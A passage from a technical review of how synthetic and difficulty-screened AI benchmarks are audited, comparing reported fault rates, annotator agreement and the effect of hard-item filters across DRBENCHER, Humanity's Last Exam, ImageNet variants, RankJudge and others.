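Converted to counts, the percentages are 23 items with faulty evidence, 37 with a faulty question and 49 with at least one of these problems, so 11 had both. Nearly half of the items with faulty evidence also had a faulty question, compared with 7% of the others. One mistake may cause both problems, for example if the model misreads a page and then writes a confusing question based on that misreading. The auditors read half of the benchmark, so sampling error is small, and probably between 10% and 15% of all 800 items would fail this audit.

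The audit adds little information about second answers, and the 80% rule described earlier is a weak check for them. The rule discards a question only if at least 15 of the 18 attempts give the same wrong answer. In the later evaluation, the six models gave the keyed answer to about 30% of the English questions on average. A second valid answer that was equally easy to find would therefore appear in about five of the 18 attempts. Even if each attempt had a 60% chance of reaching the second answer, the rule would discard the question about 3% of the time. Several rival answers would be even harder to detect because they would split the attempts.

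Attempts that end without an answer weaken the rule further. If two of the six models never finish, only 12 attempts remain, too few to reach 15 even if all agree. This could happen fairly often if the check used the same limits as the later evaluation, which allowed 40 tool calls per question. There, DeepSeek-V4-Flash exceeded the limit on 75.5% of the English questions at its highest reasoning setting.

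The auditors worked from the evidence list because Wang and colleagues thought the questions were too difficult for people to answer on the open web. For the Korvald question, the list would contain statements about Korvald, her teacher, her bridge and her medal, each with a source page. All of them could be accurate, but none would mention Jonas Reth. The auditors could reject a question whose wording was plainly vague, but they would have no reason to suspect one that also fit someone missing from the list. They would also accept a false statement if its source page contained the same mistake.

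The 100% result is also less reassuring than it looks, because the model wrote each question and answer from the same evidence that the auditors used.

Wang and colleagues also had six people try to answer the questions with a browser but no AI assistant. Each attempted 100 questions, and together they solved 22% within the two-hour limit. When an answer was rejected, the person had to keep looking. Somebody could check the rejected answers against the questions, and any that met every condition would be a second correct answer.

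The low success rate is also relevant to LoHoSearch. Its annotators had the advantage of knowing the stored answer, but finding another correct answer resembles solving the question again. If people usually fail to solve such questions in two hours, failing to find another answer is fairly weak evidence that none exists.

### DRBENCHER

*DRBENCHER* (Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian, 2026) describes a generator of questions that require both browsing and calculation. A question might describe a mountain without naming it and ask for the air pressure at its summit. A program selects the entity, fetches its figures from Wikidata or a specialist database, and computes the answer with a formula before a model writes anything.

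The model, gpt-oss-120b, then turns facts from the knowledge graph into clues. The pipeline requires at least three clues that match recorded facts and are supported by Wikipedia. The same model writes the question. The pipeline then recomputes the answer, checks whether the question contains the answer or the entity's name, and rejects ambiguous wording. Finally, it filters questions by difficulty and removes near-duplicates.

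Seven experienced annotators reviewed the 354 remaining questions in five subjects. They saw the answer, the chain of facts behind it, the code and the relevant Wikipedia articles. The first author then went through the annotations and gave the final verdicts, judging 86 questions (24%) faulty.

| Fault | Items | Why the pipeline could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated or incorrect source data | 30 | The recomputed answer uses the same data |
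| Ambiguous description | 24 | The check has to recognize that other entities fit |
| Claim invented by the model | 19 | The claim resembles a real fact, or enters when the model writes the question |
| Wrong entity | 9 | The formula works for any entity that has the required figures |
| Property of a related entity given to the target | 4 | Both facts are in the graph, but the question merges them |

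Financial questions account for 22 of the 30 data faults, since company figures change every quarter. Rerunning the code can't detect such a fault, because correct code gives the same wrong answer from the same outdated number. The paper reports an overall validity rate of 76%, which rises to 84% if the 30 items with outdated or incorrect data are counted as valid.

Some of the invented claims came from small changes in wording. In seven biochemistry questions, the model wrote that an organism "produced" a compound that Wikidata lists as "found in" that organism. A compound can be present in a plant that did not make it, so the source does not support the new wording. The check that compares clues with Wikipedia evidently accepted these clues, perhaps because the compound and the organism were both right. In another subject, the model called two unrelated capes "twin headlands" while writing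 the question. The individual clues had already passed their check by then, and no later check compares the finished question with the facts. LoHoSearch's coverage check does make that comparison.

The question about Nufenen Pass, in the Alps, has a different fault. It states that the pass borders the Uri Alps, but Wikidata records that the pass lies in the Lepontine Alps and that the Lepontine Alps border the Uri Alps. A judge that only checked whether the names appear in the source would miss the error, because they all do. It would have to follow both facts to see that the question's claim is false.

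An outdated figure makes the answer key wrong, but a false clue may only make the entity harder to find. A model that identifies the entity from the other clues can still give the keyed answer. The share of wrong answer keys is therefore probably lower than the 24% of questions that are faulty.

Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian evaluated models only on the 268 questions that people had accepted. Before human review, 24% of the generator's questions were faulty, so anyone who runs it to create a new test, as the paper proposes, should expect a similar share of faulty questions.

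### Disagreement among the DRBENCHER annotators

Two annotators independently assessed 159 of the questions and gave the same verdict on 76%. Krippendorff's alpha, which adjusts for chance, was only 0.30:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The paper cites 0.667 as the minimum for relying on labels without further review, so the first author made the final decisions.

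The agreement figures for the five subjects imply that both annotators rejected 18 questions, only one rejected 38, and neither rejected 103. The faulty share of these 159 questions could be anywhere from 11% to 35%, depending on how the first author resolved the 38 disagreements. Sampling error for the whole set gives a narrower range, about 20% to 29%.

Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian attribute the low alpha to the difficulty of finding faults when most items are sound. Alpha does tend to fall when one verdict is much more common than the other, but that explains only part of the low value. If the annotators had disagreed just as often while giving each verdict half the time, alpha would have been 0.52, still below the threshold.

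The subjects of the disagreements give a better explanation. Of the 38 cases, 25 involved a possible false claim and 15 involved ambiguity, including seven that involved both. Only four were about outdated data, which an annotator can look up. Agreement was lowest in biochemistry (alpha = 0.10), where annotators without specialist training had to decide, for example, whether a compound comes naturally from a plant.

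### Whether the filter model affects the answer keys

Because gpt-oss-120b both wrote the questions and applied the difficulty filter, the team repeated the filtering with Llama 4 Maverick. In this comparison, gpt-oss-120b kept 113 questions and Llama kept 193. Both kept 89 of the same questions, with identical answer keys. The team takes this as confirmation that correct answers come from the generation pipeline and do not depend on the filter model.

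The comparison checked each key against itself, because the program computes every key before the filter runs and the filter can only keep or discard questions. All 89 keys would therefore have matched even if every one had been wrong.

The comparison shows that the choice of model changes which questions enter the benchmark. Together, the two filters kept 217 different questions, but only 41% of these passed both. If one set had a higher share of faulty questions, switching filters would change the benchmark's quality even if the answer keys stayed the same. The team could test this by comparing the human verdicts on the questions each filter kept. It could test the keys by recomputing them from an independent data source.

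### Audits that leave out some kinds of fault

*YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that turns a user's documents into a test. Several models receive a passage and a summary of the whole document, then write questions, answers and supporting quotations. Ordinary code compares each question's quotations with the passage and drops the question if their average match is 85% or lower. The tool also merges nearly identical questions.

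The code checks that a quotation is in the passage, but not that it supports the answer. A model could quote "Korvald was shortlisted for the Aldous Medal" word for word and give Korvald as the winner. Because the code allows imperfect matches, it might even accept a long quotation from which the model had dropped the word "not".

In the audit, three annotators from a trained group of 20 assessed each of 2,000 questions. A question counted as valid if the majority found it clear, sensible and answerable from the source. About 85% were valid. The rate was 96% for questions written by o3-mini, 81% for those by Qwen2.5 32B and lower for some other models. o3-mini's questions were also the least varied, which may mean that they covered only simple facts.

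The written criteria for "valid" don't require the stored answer to be correct, so a clear question with a wrong key meets them. The annotators could see the answer, and some may have rejected a question because of it, but the 15% is not an estimate of how many keys are wrong.

In *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how models handle misleading context, two annotators approved 149 of 150 items. But the audit defined faults narrowly. It assumed that the source facts were correct and checked only whether the texts followed the intended design, so outdated figures like DRBENCHER's would not count as faults.

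*KLEAR* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presents a Korean-language benchmark that tests whether models can apply knowledge as well as recall it. GPT-5.5 wrote 1,964 candidate questions and judged each against 11 criteria, an unusually long list. A question passed only if it met these criteria and a weaker model answered it incorrectly. Of the candidates, 623 passed, some after revision. People examined 301 of these and found a defect in 49, or 16.3%.

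The most common defect was poor readability. Annotators judged that the supplied knowledge was insufficient for only six questions and that 13 did not require the intended kind of reasoning. GPT-5.5 revised the 49 defective questions using the annotators' comments, and 35 passed a second human review. The revision had introduced a new fault in eight of the other 14. Repaired questions therefore need another full check, so some caution is warranted about the 124 questions that annotators reworded in LoHoSearch.

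*ToolHACE* (2026) describes a dataset for detecting false statements by models that use tools. Three judges, GPT-5.2, gpt-oss-120b and GLM 5.2, had to confirm each test item. OpenAI developed the first two, although the paper describes all three as coming from different families. Ten people then checked 50 examples each. They agreed with 97% of the labels on answers without false statements, but with only 90% of those on answers that relied on a missing tool. For two of the categories, they usually agreed about which passage was at fault and disagreed about how to classify the fault. Such errors matter to a user who wants to compare types of false statement, but not to one who only wants to detect them.

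### Faults found after publication

Researchers used some benchmarks before anyone audited them. LoCoMo tests memory over long conversations that models generated and people then verified and edited. *We audited LoCoMo* (penfieldlabs, 2026) reports that 99 of the benchmark's 1,540 answer keys (6.4%) contain errors that affect scores, including invented facts. Human editing of the conversations evidently did not keep errors out of the answer keys.

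*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) examined MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations. Five copies of an auditing agent flagged 279 of the 1,047 test labels (26.6%) as likely errors. Physicians reviewed seven cases and agreed with the agent each time. This is encouraging, but such a small sample leaves much uncertainty. If only 65% of the flags were right, seven randomly chosen flags would still all be right about one time in twenty, and the correctly flagged errors would make up about 17% of the labels. The reviews also don't measure how many errors the agent missed.

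The same paper suggests keeping some of the unanswerable questions, which another team might delete, and changing their answer key to "not applicable", so that the test rewards models for declining to answer.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) shows how much the share of invalid questions depends on what counts as invalid. People inspected the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a human-written set of school mathematics problems, and considered about 30 invalid. Roughly 28 of these had grading problems, such as a grader that might reject a correct answer because of its format. About one question was ambiguous, and about one had a wrong answer key. A researcher who used a better grader would therefore face an invalid rate of about 2% instead of about 30%.

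### Why the rates do not form a ranking

| Benchmark | Items examined | What counted as a fault | Share with a fault | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoHoSearch (Zhao and colleagues) | About 556, all that passed the automated checks | Anything that needed rewording or removal | 24.5%, including 2.2% removed | Professional annotators |
| EvoBrowseComp (Wang and colleagues) | 400 of 800 finished items | Evidence that differs from its source, or an inconsistent or ambiguous question | 12.2% | Two of the authors |
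| *DRBENCHER* | 354, all that passed the automated checks | Wrong entity, ambiguity, false description or outdated data | 24.3% | Seven annotators, then the first author |
| YourBench (Shashidhar and colleagues) | 2,000 generated questions | Unclear, illogical or not answerable from the source | About 15% | Majority of three annotators |
| *KLEAR* | 301 of 623 that passed the automated checks | Failure or doubt on any of five criteria | 16.3% | One to four annotators, any of whom could reject |
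| *ToolHACE* | 500 examples | Wrong label or wrongly marked passage | 3% to 10%, by category | Ten annotators, 50 examples each |
| *MisleadQA* | 150 of 959 published items | Text that departs from the intended design | 0.7% | Two annotators for each item |
| LoCoMo (penfieldlabs) | All 1,540 answer keys | Key errors that affect scores | 6.4% | The company |

DRBENCHER's error rate in the table is twice EvoBrowseComp's, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because the audits checked for different faults. DRBENCHER's annotators looked for outdated figures and false claims in the question, whereas EvoBrowseComp's auditors compared items with a fixed set of pages. Excluding data faults would lower DRBENCHER's rate to about 16%. EvoBrowseComp's auditors did not search for second answers, which could only have raised its rate.

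LoHoSearch can have the highest rate in the table or one of the lowest, depending on how the rate is defined. Its annotators removed 2.2% of the questions, compared with 24.3% for DRBENCHER, but they changed or removed 24.5%. Including every question whose uniqueness they could not confirm would raise the rate further. These figures are all correct, but readers could rank the benchmarks very differently depending on which figure they took from each paper.

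The audits also took place at different stages. LoHoSearch, DRBENCHER and KLEAR used human review to decide which items to publish, so their rates apply to items that had passed only the automated checks, and the published versions should contain fewer errors. EvoBrowseComp's rate applies to the finished benchmark. To measure the errors that remain after human review, a team would need a second group of people to audit the published items. Given how often DRBENCHER's annotators disagreed, a second group would probably reject some of the 268 questions that the first review accepted.

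The rule for combining verdicts also affects the rates. In KLEAR, a question went back for revision if any annotator doubted it. If each annotator independently rejected 5% of sound questions by mistake, two annotators would reject nearly 10% under KLEAR's rule. A majority vote of three, as in YourBench, would reject less than 1%.

### People as the standard

Like model judges, human auditors miss some faulty items and reject some sound ones. If they catch 70% of faulty items and wrongly reject 5% of sound ones, they would report a faulty share of about 8% for a benchmark in which the true share is 5%, and about 25% for one in which it is 30%. The audit would make the two benchmarks look more alike than they are.

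Measures of agreement are meant to help detect such errors, but papers use different ones, so their values are not directly comparable. Shashidhar and colleagues report 0.71 on Gwet's AC1, which they interpret as substantial agreement, while DRBENCHER reports 0.30 on another measure. Both measures compare observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance, but AC1's estimate of chance agreement is much lower when one verdict is very common.

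If about 80% of the individual ratings in YourBench were "valid", an AC1 of 0.71 means that two annotators agreed about 80% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha would be only about 0.4. DRBENCHER's annotators would score about 0.63 on AC1. The two groups therefore agreed about equally well, and most of the apparent difference comes from the choice of formula.

High agreement would not prove that the auditors were right either. Two people who read the same evidence list will both miss an answer that is not in it, just as two judges with the same prompt can share an error. Auditors who helped build a benchmark may also overlook another reading of a question because they know what it was meant to say. EvoBrowseComp's auditors were two of its authors, while MisleadQA's annotators had not helped build its items.

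A team could test its auditors the way it would test a judge, by mixing items with known faults into the sample and counting how many the auditors catch. The planted faults should include second correct answers and outdated facts, since people are likely to miss those when they rely on the materials the pipeline supplies. Specialist questions would need auditors with the relevant training.

### Tests that rely on rankings instead of an audit

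Some builders avoid human review by comparing a synthetic test with an established one. In *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) generated questions from the source texts of five existing datasets. Llama 4 Maverick graded the correctness of each answer from 1 to 10, and most of the larger generators averaged more than 9.5. But the average can exceed 9.5 even when 5% of the answers are completely wrong, if those receive a 1 and the rest receive a 10.

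Their main evidence is that the best synthetic tests ranked models in nearly the same order as the human-written questions did, with a correlation of about 0.96. This supports using the tests to compare models, but it is weak evidence that the items are sound. When all models match faulty keys equally often, faulty items lower every score without changing the order, as the earlier formula shows. A low correlation is also hard to interpret. The correlation was only 0.61 for questions by GPT-4.1-mini, which Majurski and Matuszek attribute to long, detailed questions that were too easy.

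Eight models ranked in the same order by average score on YourBench's imitation of the MMLU benchmark as on the original. The human audit covered questions about other documents, but if the imitation was of similar quality, about 15% of its questions were invalid even though the rankings matched.

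## Audits of benchmarks that keep the questions models fail

By the earlier arithmetic, keeping only the questions that a model gets wrong should raise the share of faulty items. The difficulty filters of DRBENCHER and EvoBrowseComp may have had this effect, but their auditors read only items that had passed the filters, so there is no error rate from before filtering to compare. Researchers have measured the effect on other tests, most of them written by humans. Those tests share only the screening step with synthetic pipelines, so they show how screening affects existing faults but not how many faults a model would write. *RankJudge* is the exception, since a model wrote and checked all of its items.

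### Photographs that every classifier gets wrong

The most detailed measurements come from ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people sorted into 1,000 categories. Two research groups later had people relabel its 50,000 validation photographs, so Guo could apply different screens and count the wrong labels among the photographs each one kept. Some screens kept every photograph that one image classifier got wrong. Stricter ones required several classifiers to fail, or one classifier to fail on several crops of the same photograph. The table uses the newer relabeling.

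| Rule for keeping a photograph | Share kept | Wrong labels among those kept |
|---|---|---|
| No screen | 100% | 11.1% |
| One standard classifier fails | 24% | 28% |
| At least 40 of 66 classifiers fail | 15% | 38% |
| At least 50 of 66 fail | 11% | 42% |
| All 66 fail | 4% | 61% |

The results lie close to a single curve. If f is the fraction of photographs that the screen keeps, then:

share of wrong labels ≈ 1.3 × original share × f^(−0.47)

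Each time the number of photographs kept halves, the share with wrong labels rises by a factor of about 1.4. For example, keeping 10% of the photographs instead of 20% would raise the share from 31% to about 43%. Each halving removes about 31% of the wrongly labeled photographs, because a classifier sometimes gives the same wrong label as the original annotators. If none of them were removed, the share would double with each halving.

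Under the older relabeling, 69% of the photographs that all 66 classifiers missed have wrong labels. The two relabelings differ on 14% of all photographs, so the exact rates are uncertain, but under both, the share of wrong labels rises as the selection gets stricter.

Many of the correctly labeled photographs that remained were also not what a benchmark builder would want. In the newer relabeling, 26% of the photographs that all 66 classifiers missed had a correct label but showed several objects, so a classifier could be marked wrong for naming another object in the photograph. Only 11% had a correct label and showed a single object.

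Guo also compared the strictest screen with a common method for finding wrong labels, which ranks photographs by the classifiers' confidence in the stored label. Guo took as many of the lowest-ranked photographs as the screen had kept. Of these, 58% had wrong labels, and the screen had also kept 77% of them. A strict difficulty screen therefore works much like a search for label errors, but the benchmark's builder publishes the photographs it finds instead of correcting their labels.

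The curve predicted the results of screens built from 36 other classifiers with an average error of 2.4 percentage points, but those tests used the same photographs. Guo also tested it on ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 new photographs collected by the same method. All 66 classifiers misclassified the same 726 photographs. According to a human relabeling, 67% of those had wrong labels, while the curve had predicted 46%. Two model judges put the rate at 53%, after a correction for their known error rates. The human and model rates are both several times the 12% rate of wrong labels in the whole set.

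Label errors can also become highly concentrated when the original dataset is very clean. In CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, only 0.8% of test labels differ from the most common human answer. The best classifiers rarely miss a correctly labeled picture, so few sound items survive a strict screen. The strictest screens kept between 13 and 36 pictures, about half of which had wrong labels. This agrees with the earlier calculation that a better solver leaves a larger share of faulty items.

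When a screen limits the possible answers, the number of items it keeps is a poor guide to the share with wrong labels. Guo tested a rule like the one used to build ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs. The rule lets the classifier choose among only 200 of the 1,000 categories. It kept 2.3% of the photographs, and 24% of those had wrong labels, far below the predicted 60%. When Guo allowed all 1,000 categories, the rule kept three times as many photographs, but the share with wrong labels rose only to 28%.

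Guo's curve may not carry over to written questions, especially if the solver shares mistakes with a model that wrote the answer keys.

### Difficult image sets after publication

ImageNet-Hard contains 10,980 images, about half of them from ImageNet. Its builders kept images that the model CLIP could not classify in any of 324 croppings. They then removed 2,280 images with debatable labels and estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were wrong. Guo matched 5,646 images to the relabeled ImageNet photographs and found that, for 32% of those with a clear verdict, none of the benchmark's accepted answers was correct.

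The other half comes mainly from sketches and from photographs of objects in unusual positions. One annotator tried to label 200 of these, could decide on 143, and found wrong labels on 41% of those. In a test on images with known labels, the same annotator missed 4 of 14 wrong labels. Correcting for these misses raises the estimate to 57%, but with an interval from 40% to 90%.

ImageNet-A had no such excess. The annotator found wrong labels on 10% of the images that could be decided, about the same as in ImageNet as a whole. After the screen, people selected clear pictures of single objects, which probably removed many faults. But the annotator was unsure about 60 of the 200 images, so the true share of wrong labels could be from 7% to 37%.

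The same audit tested two recent judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. An image counted as mislabeled only if both judges flagged it. On ImageNet photographs that had passed strict screens, the pair caught 68% of the wrong labels and kept about 89% of the correct ones. On ImageNet-Hard, they caught only 40% of the wrong labels. On ImageNet-A, they caught just one of the 14 wrong labels that the annotator had found.

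These differences undermine the Rogan–Gladen correction, which assumes that a judge's rates stay the same across sets. With rates measured on ImageNet, the correction gave an estimate that 0% to 3% of ImageNet-A's labels were wrong, but the annotator found 10%.

Correcting the labels changed scores less than one might expect from the error rates. On the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard, the best of 103 models rose from 62.5% to 70.5% when Guo accepted the corrected answers as well as the original ones. That method still gives a model credit for matching a wrong label. When Guo scored only the photographs that had corrected answers, and accepted only those answers, the same model's score rose from 64.3% to 65.3%. It gained credit for 26% of the answers previously marked wrong but lost credit for 13% of those previously marked right. The ranking hardly changed, and no model in the top ten moved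 more than two places.

Guo also tested VQA v2, for which people wrote questions about pictures. Ten other people answered each question, and the most common answer became the key. Guo called a key disputed if fewer than five of the ten had given it. For one question about why an animal's stripe looks the way it does, the key is "photoshop", which only one person answered.

About 19% of the questions had disputed keys. The share was 44% among questions a typical vision-language model got wrong, 59% among those that three models all failed, and 66% among those that all six failed. The ImageNet curve predicted these rates with an average error of 1.6 points. A disputed key may still be correct, though. Guo also counted a model as wrong unless it gave the stored answer exactly. When Guo accepted any answer that at least three people had given, as the benchmark does, disputed keys made up 77%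 of the questions that every model failed.

AdVQA, another human-written set, kept questions that had fooled a model, yet only about 10% of its questions had this kind of disagreement, compared with 19% in VQA v2. To enter AdVQA, a question needed at least two people to agree that it could be answered from the picture, which may have removed ambiguous questions. The two sets also had different questions and pictures, so the human check may not explain the whole difference.

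### Humanity's Last Exam

People also wrote the 2,500 difficult academic questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* article on the exam, explains that researchers needed a harder test because leading models already scored above 90% on tests such as MMLU. The exam's makers screened each question against models before experts reviewed it (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). A wrong answer key would have made a question more likely to pass this screen.

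The expert review could have removed such questions, but reviewers did not have to check a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes, a short time for a question meant to challenge specialists.

In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, reported that 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with published evidence. The exam's makers later ran their own reviews and found lower rates. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (*HLE-Verified*, 2026) then reviewed the whole exam with experts and models. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle the other 689.

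| Review | Questions covered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | Answer conflicts with published evidence | 29% (±3.7 points) |
| Phan and colleagues | All subjects | Expert reviewers disagree with the answer | 15.4% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | The same | 18%, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough |
| Zhai and colleagues | All subjects | Question, answer or worked solution revised | 46% |
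| Zhai and colleagues | All subjects | Validity unresolved | 28% |

Much of the gap between 29% and 18% could come from the rule for combining reviewers' judgments. If one dissenting expert is enough to reject a question, the makers' figure rises to 25%, close to the lower end of FutureHouse's range. A single dissenter may have found a real error or may not know the evidence that supports the answer, so this stricter rule probably catches more faulty questions but also rejects more sound ones. The two reviews also covered slightly different subjects, and an answer can conflict with one published paper but agree with another.

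The 46% figure is higher mainly because it includes faults that don't affect scores. Many revisions changed only the worked solution, which graders don't use. Zhai and colleagues' test scores allow an estimate of how many revisions changed the question or the answer. Each model's gain on the whole text-only exam was about 26% of its gain on the questions with such changes, so those questions must make up about 26% of the exam. Some of these changes only repaired notation, so the share of wrong answer keys would be lower, but the unresolved questions may contain further faults.

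Experts could also settle questions more easily in some subjects than in others. Among the questions not accepted at first, reviewers considered about 38% of the biology and medicine answers wrong, and they left about two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers in physics, engineering and the humanities unresolved. An audit limited to biology and chemistry would therefore give a clearer count of errors than one covering every subject, but its error rate might not apply to other subjects.

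Even a revised answer key can be disputed. One question concerns speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having another model draft text for it to accept or reject. It asks what fraction of the draft the main model should accept if both models are the same. The original key was "less than 1", because small numerical differences between computations on the hardware can cause rejections. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is correct in theory, but an engineer testing real software could reasonably defend the original key.

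### What happened to scores on corrected questions

The next table shows text-only results from *HLE-Verified*. "Changed questions" are those whose wording or answer the team revised. The last column is calculated from the others, assuming changed questions make up 26% of the exam.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised | Other questions, approximate |
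|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% | 36% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% | 32% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% | 24% |

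Before the revision, the changed questions looked like the hardest part of the exam. Afterwards, every model did at least as well on them as on the other questions, and most did much better. This would be expected if many of the changed questions had passed the original screen because they were faulty rather than especially hard.

Two other explanations are possible. First, the last column includes the unresolved questions, which would lower its scores if many of them are faulty. Second, although experts made the final decisions, the team used models to suggest repairs and check the results. Some new keys could therefore be answers that models tend to give, whether or not they are right. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which develops Qwen, but Qwen3-Max gained about as much as the other models, so the revisions did not obviously favor it.

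The faults would also have limited the scores of much better models. A model that answered every unchanged question correctly, but did no better than Gemini 3 Pro on the changed ones, would have scored only about 79% on the original exam.

The revision changed the gaps between the seven models but not their ranking, except that it broke a tie between Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max. Gemini's lead over DeepSeek fell from 15.5 points to 11.8, partly because Gemini had given the original answer more often than DeepSeek on the changed questions. If the revised keys are right, some of Gemini's original lead came from questions that didn't measure ability properly.

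Models also tended to be less confident about badly worded questions. When the team repaired the wording, average confidence rose by about 2 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model. Builders might use low confidence to choose which questions to check first, but this would also flag sound questions that are hard.

None of these reviews included the questions that models had answered correctly during screening, so the reviews can't show how much of the exam's error rate comes from screening and how much from the difficulty of writing such questions.

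The exam's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. It leaves out more than half of the original exam, so its questions may differ from the original set in difficulty as well as accuracy. A higher score on HLE-Diamond would therefore not by itself show how much errors in the original exam had lowered scores.

### The errors that remain on older tests

Faulty questions can dominate the ones that models miss even in a test with no difficulty filter. As models improve, they answer more of the sound questions correctly, so the faulty ones make up a growing share of their apparent errors.

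Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked samples from fifteen older benchmarks, most of them human-written. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong stored answers and removed badly written questions. On most of the benchmarks, more than half of the models' errors came from faulty items, and on SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, about 75% did. One SVAMP problem states that there are 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags there are, but its stored answer is 2.

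The three logic benchmarks had few or no faults. The team attributes this to the programs that generated the benchmarks. The result supports using an oracle where one is available, but it can't show how accurate questions written by a language model would be.

The method gives only a minimum count of faults, because nobody inspected a question if every model agreed with its wrong answer key. The team's human checks were fairly reliable where they could be compared with another group's. Both groups had reviewed the same 100 mathematics questions, and they disagreed about only one, where the other group had mistakenly changed a correct answer.

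Some genuine model failures remained after the cleaning. Several models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, couldn't correctly say whether "it" meant the pen or the coffee in a question about someone who stirs coffee with a pen and finds that "it got full of ink". Three other models, when asked which of two events happened second, chose the first event more than 85% of the time. Deleting every question that models miss would remove the evidence of these failures along with the faulty questions.

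Statistics on models' answers can help people find faulty questions without reading every one. The Stanford AI Lab describes one method in a post about the study *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*. The researchers record which models answer each question correctly and calculate how success on one question relates to success on others and to the total score. Models with higher total scores should usually do better on each question, so if weaker models get a question right and stronger ones get it wrong, its answer key or wording may be faulty.

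The team applied this method to nine benchmarks and had experts review the 50 most suspicious questions in each. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of those questions were invalid, but this doesn't show what share of all the benchmark's invalid questions the method found. In GSM8K, which had 88 known invalid questions among 997, each statistic flagged many invalid questions near the top of its list but few more after that, and different statistics flagged different ones.

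The method also works only on questions that some models get right and others get wrong. If every model fails a question, strong and weak models score the same on it, so there is no correlation to calculate. A newly screened benchmark may contain many such questions, which are also the ones most likely to be faulty. The statistics would become more useful once later models could answer some of these questions.

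To reduce the human work further, the team had OpenAI's o1 review the 100 GSM8K questions mentioned earlier, along with their answer keys and examples of models' answers. When o1 called a question invalid, it was right 98% of the time. Most of the invalid questions had grading problems, which a judge can detect by comparing a model's answer with the key. The result is therefore only weak evidence that o1 could find wrong keys on difficult questions.

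After the team corrected GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second place. Faults in a benchmark can badly distort a ranking when models have similar scores, but grading problems may account for most of DeepSeek-R1's rise.

### Dropping the hardest items

*RankJudge* removes its hardest items, whereas a difficulty filter keeps them. GPT-5.5 generated 1,200 pairs of conversations and checked them for coherence, the intended flaw and unsupported claims, which left 821. The team then dropped 118 pairs on which all 21 tested models had succeeded or all had failed, since those pairs could not help rank the models.

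The team rated the difficulty of the remaining 703 pairs with the Bradley–Terry model, a method for ranking competitors from the results of their contests. Here each contest is between a tested model and a pair of conversations, and the model wins if it locates and classifies the flaw correctly. If a is the model's strength and d is the pair's difficulty, then:

chance of a correct answer = a / (a + d)

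*RankJudge* reports that its authors read 120 randomly chosen pairs out of 703 and found 17 with wrong or ambiguous labels, most of them among the hardest pairs. They removed those 17 and then the hardest 5% of the remaining pairs (34), leaving the published 652.

This probably left a fair number of faulty pairs in the published set. If the sample was typical, about 100 of the 703 pairs were faulty. The team removed 51 pairs after the audit, so even if all 51 were faulty, about 49 faulty pairs would remain, or 7.5% of the published set. Given the sampling error in the audit, this best-case share could be anywhere from roughly 2% to 15%. The share would be higher if some of the 34 hardest pairs were sound.

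The paper also supports the cut with a training experiment. The team trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on equal numbers of pairs from different difficulty levels and tested it on pairs that people had approved. The model scored more than twice as high when trained on the easiest 60% as when trained on the hardest 20%. Wrong labels may have caused the difference, but a small model might also learn less from very hard examples even if their labels are correct.

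Removing the hardest pairs barely changed the ranking. When the team put them back, the top ten models stayed in the same order and the overall rank correlation was at least 0.997. The cut therefore did little harm for the current models, but there is also no sign that it made the ranking more accurate. It could do more harm later, because sound pairs that only the best model can solve are especially useful for showing that a new model is better. The team recalculates the cut whenever the set of tested models changes, which may bring some of these pairs back.

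Checking the hardest items instead of dropping them takes more work but can preserve difficult material. At least 50 of Guo's 66 classifiers missed each of 5,735 ImageNet photographs, and both relabelings confirmed only 444 of these, about 8%, as correctly labeled pictures of a single object. The confirmed photographs were still hard for the 36 classifiers that had not been used to select them, which averaged 44% accuracy on this set, compared with 22% on all 5,735 and 79% on ImageNet as a whole.
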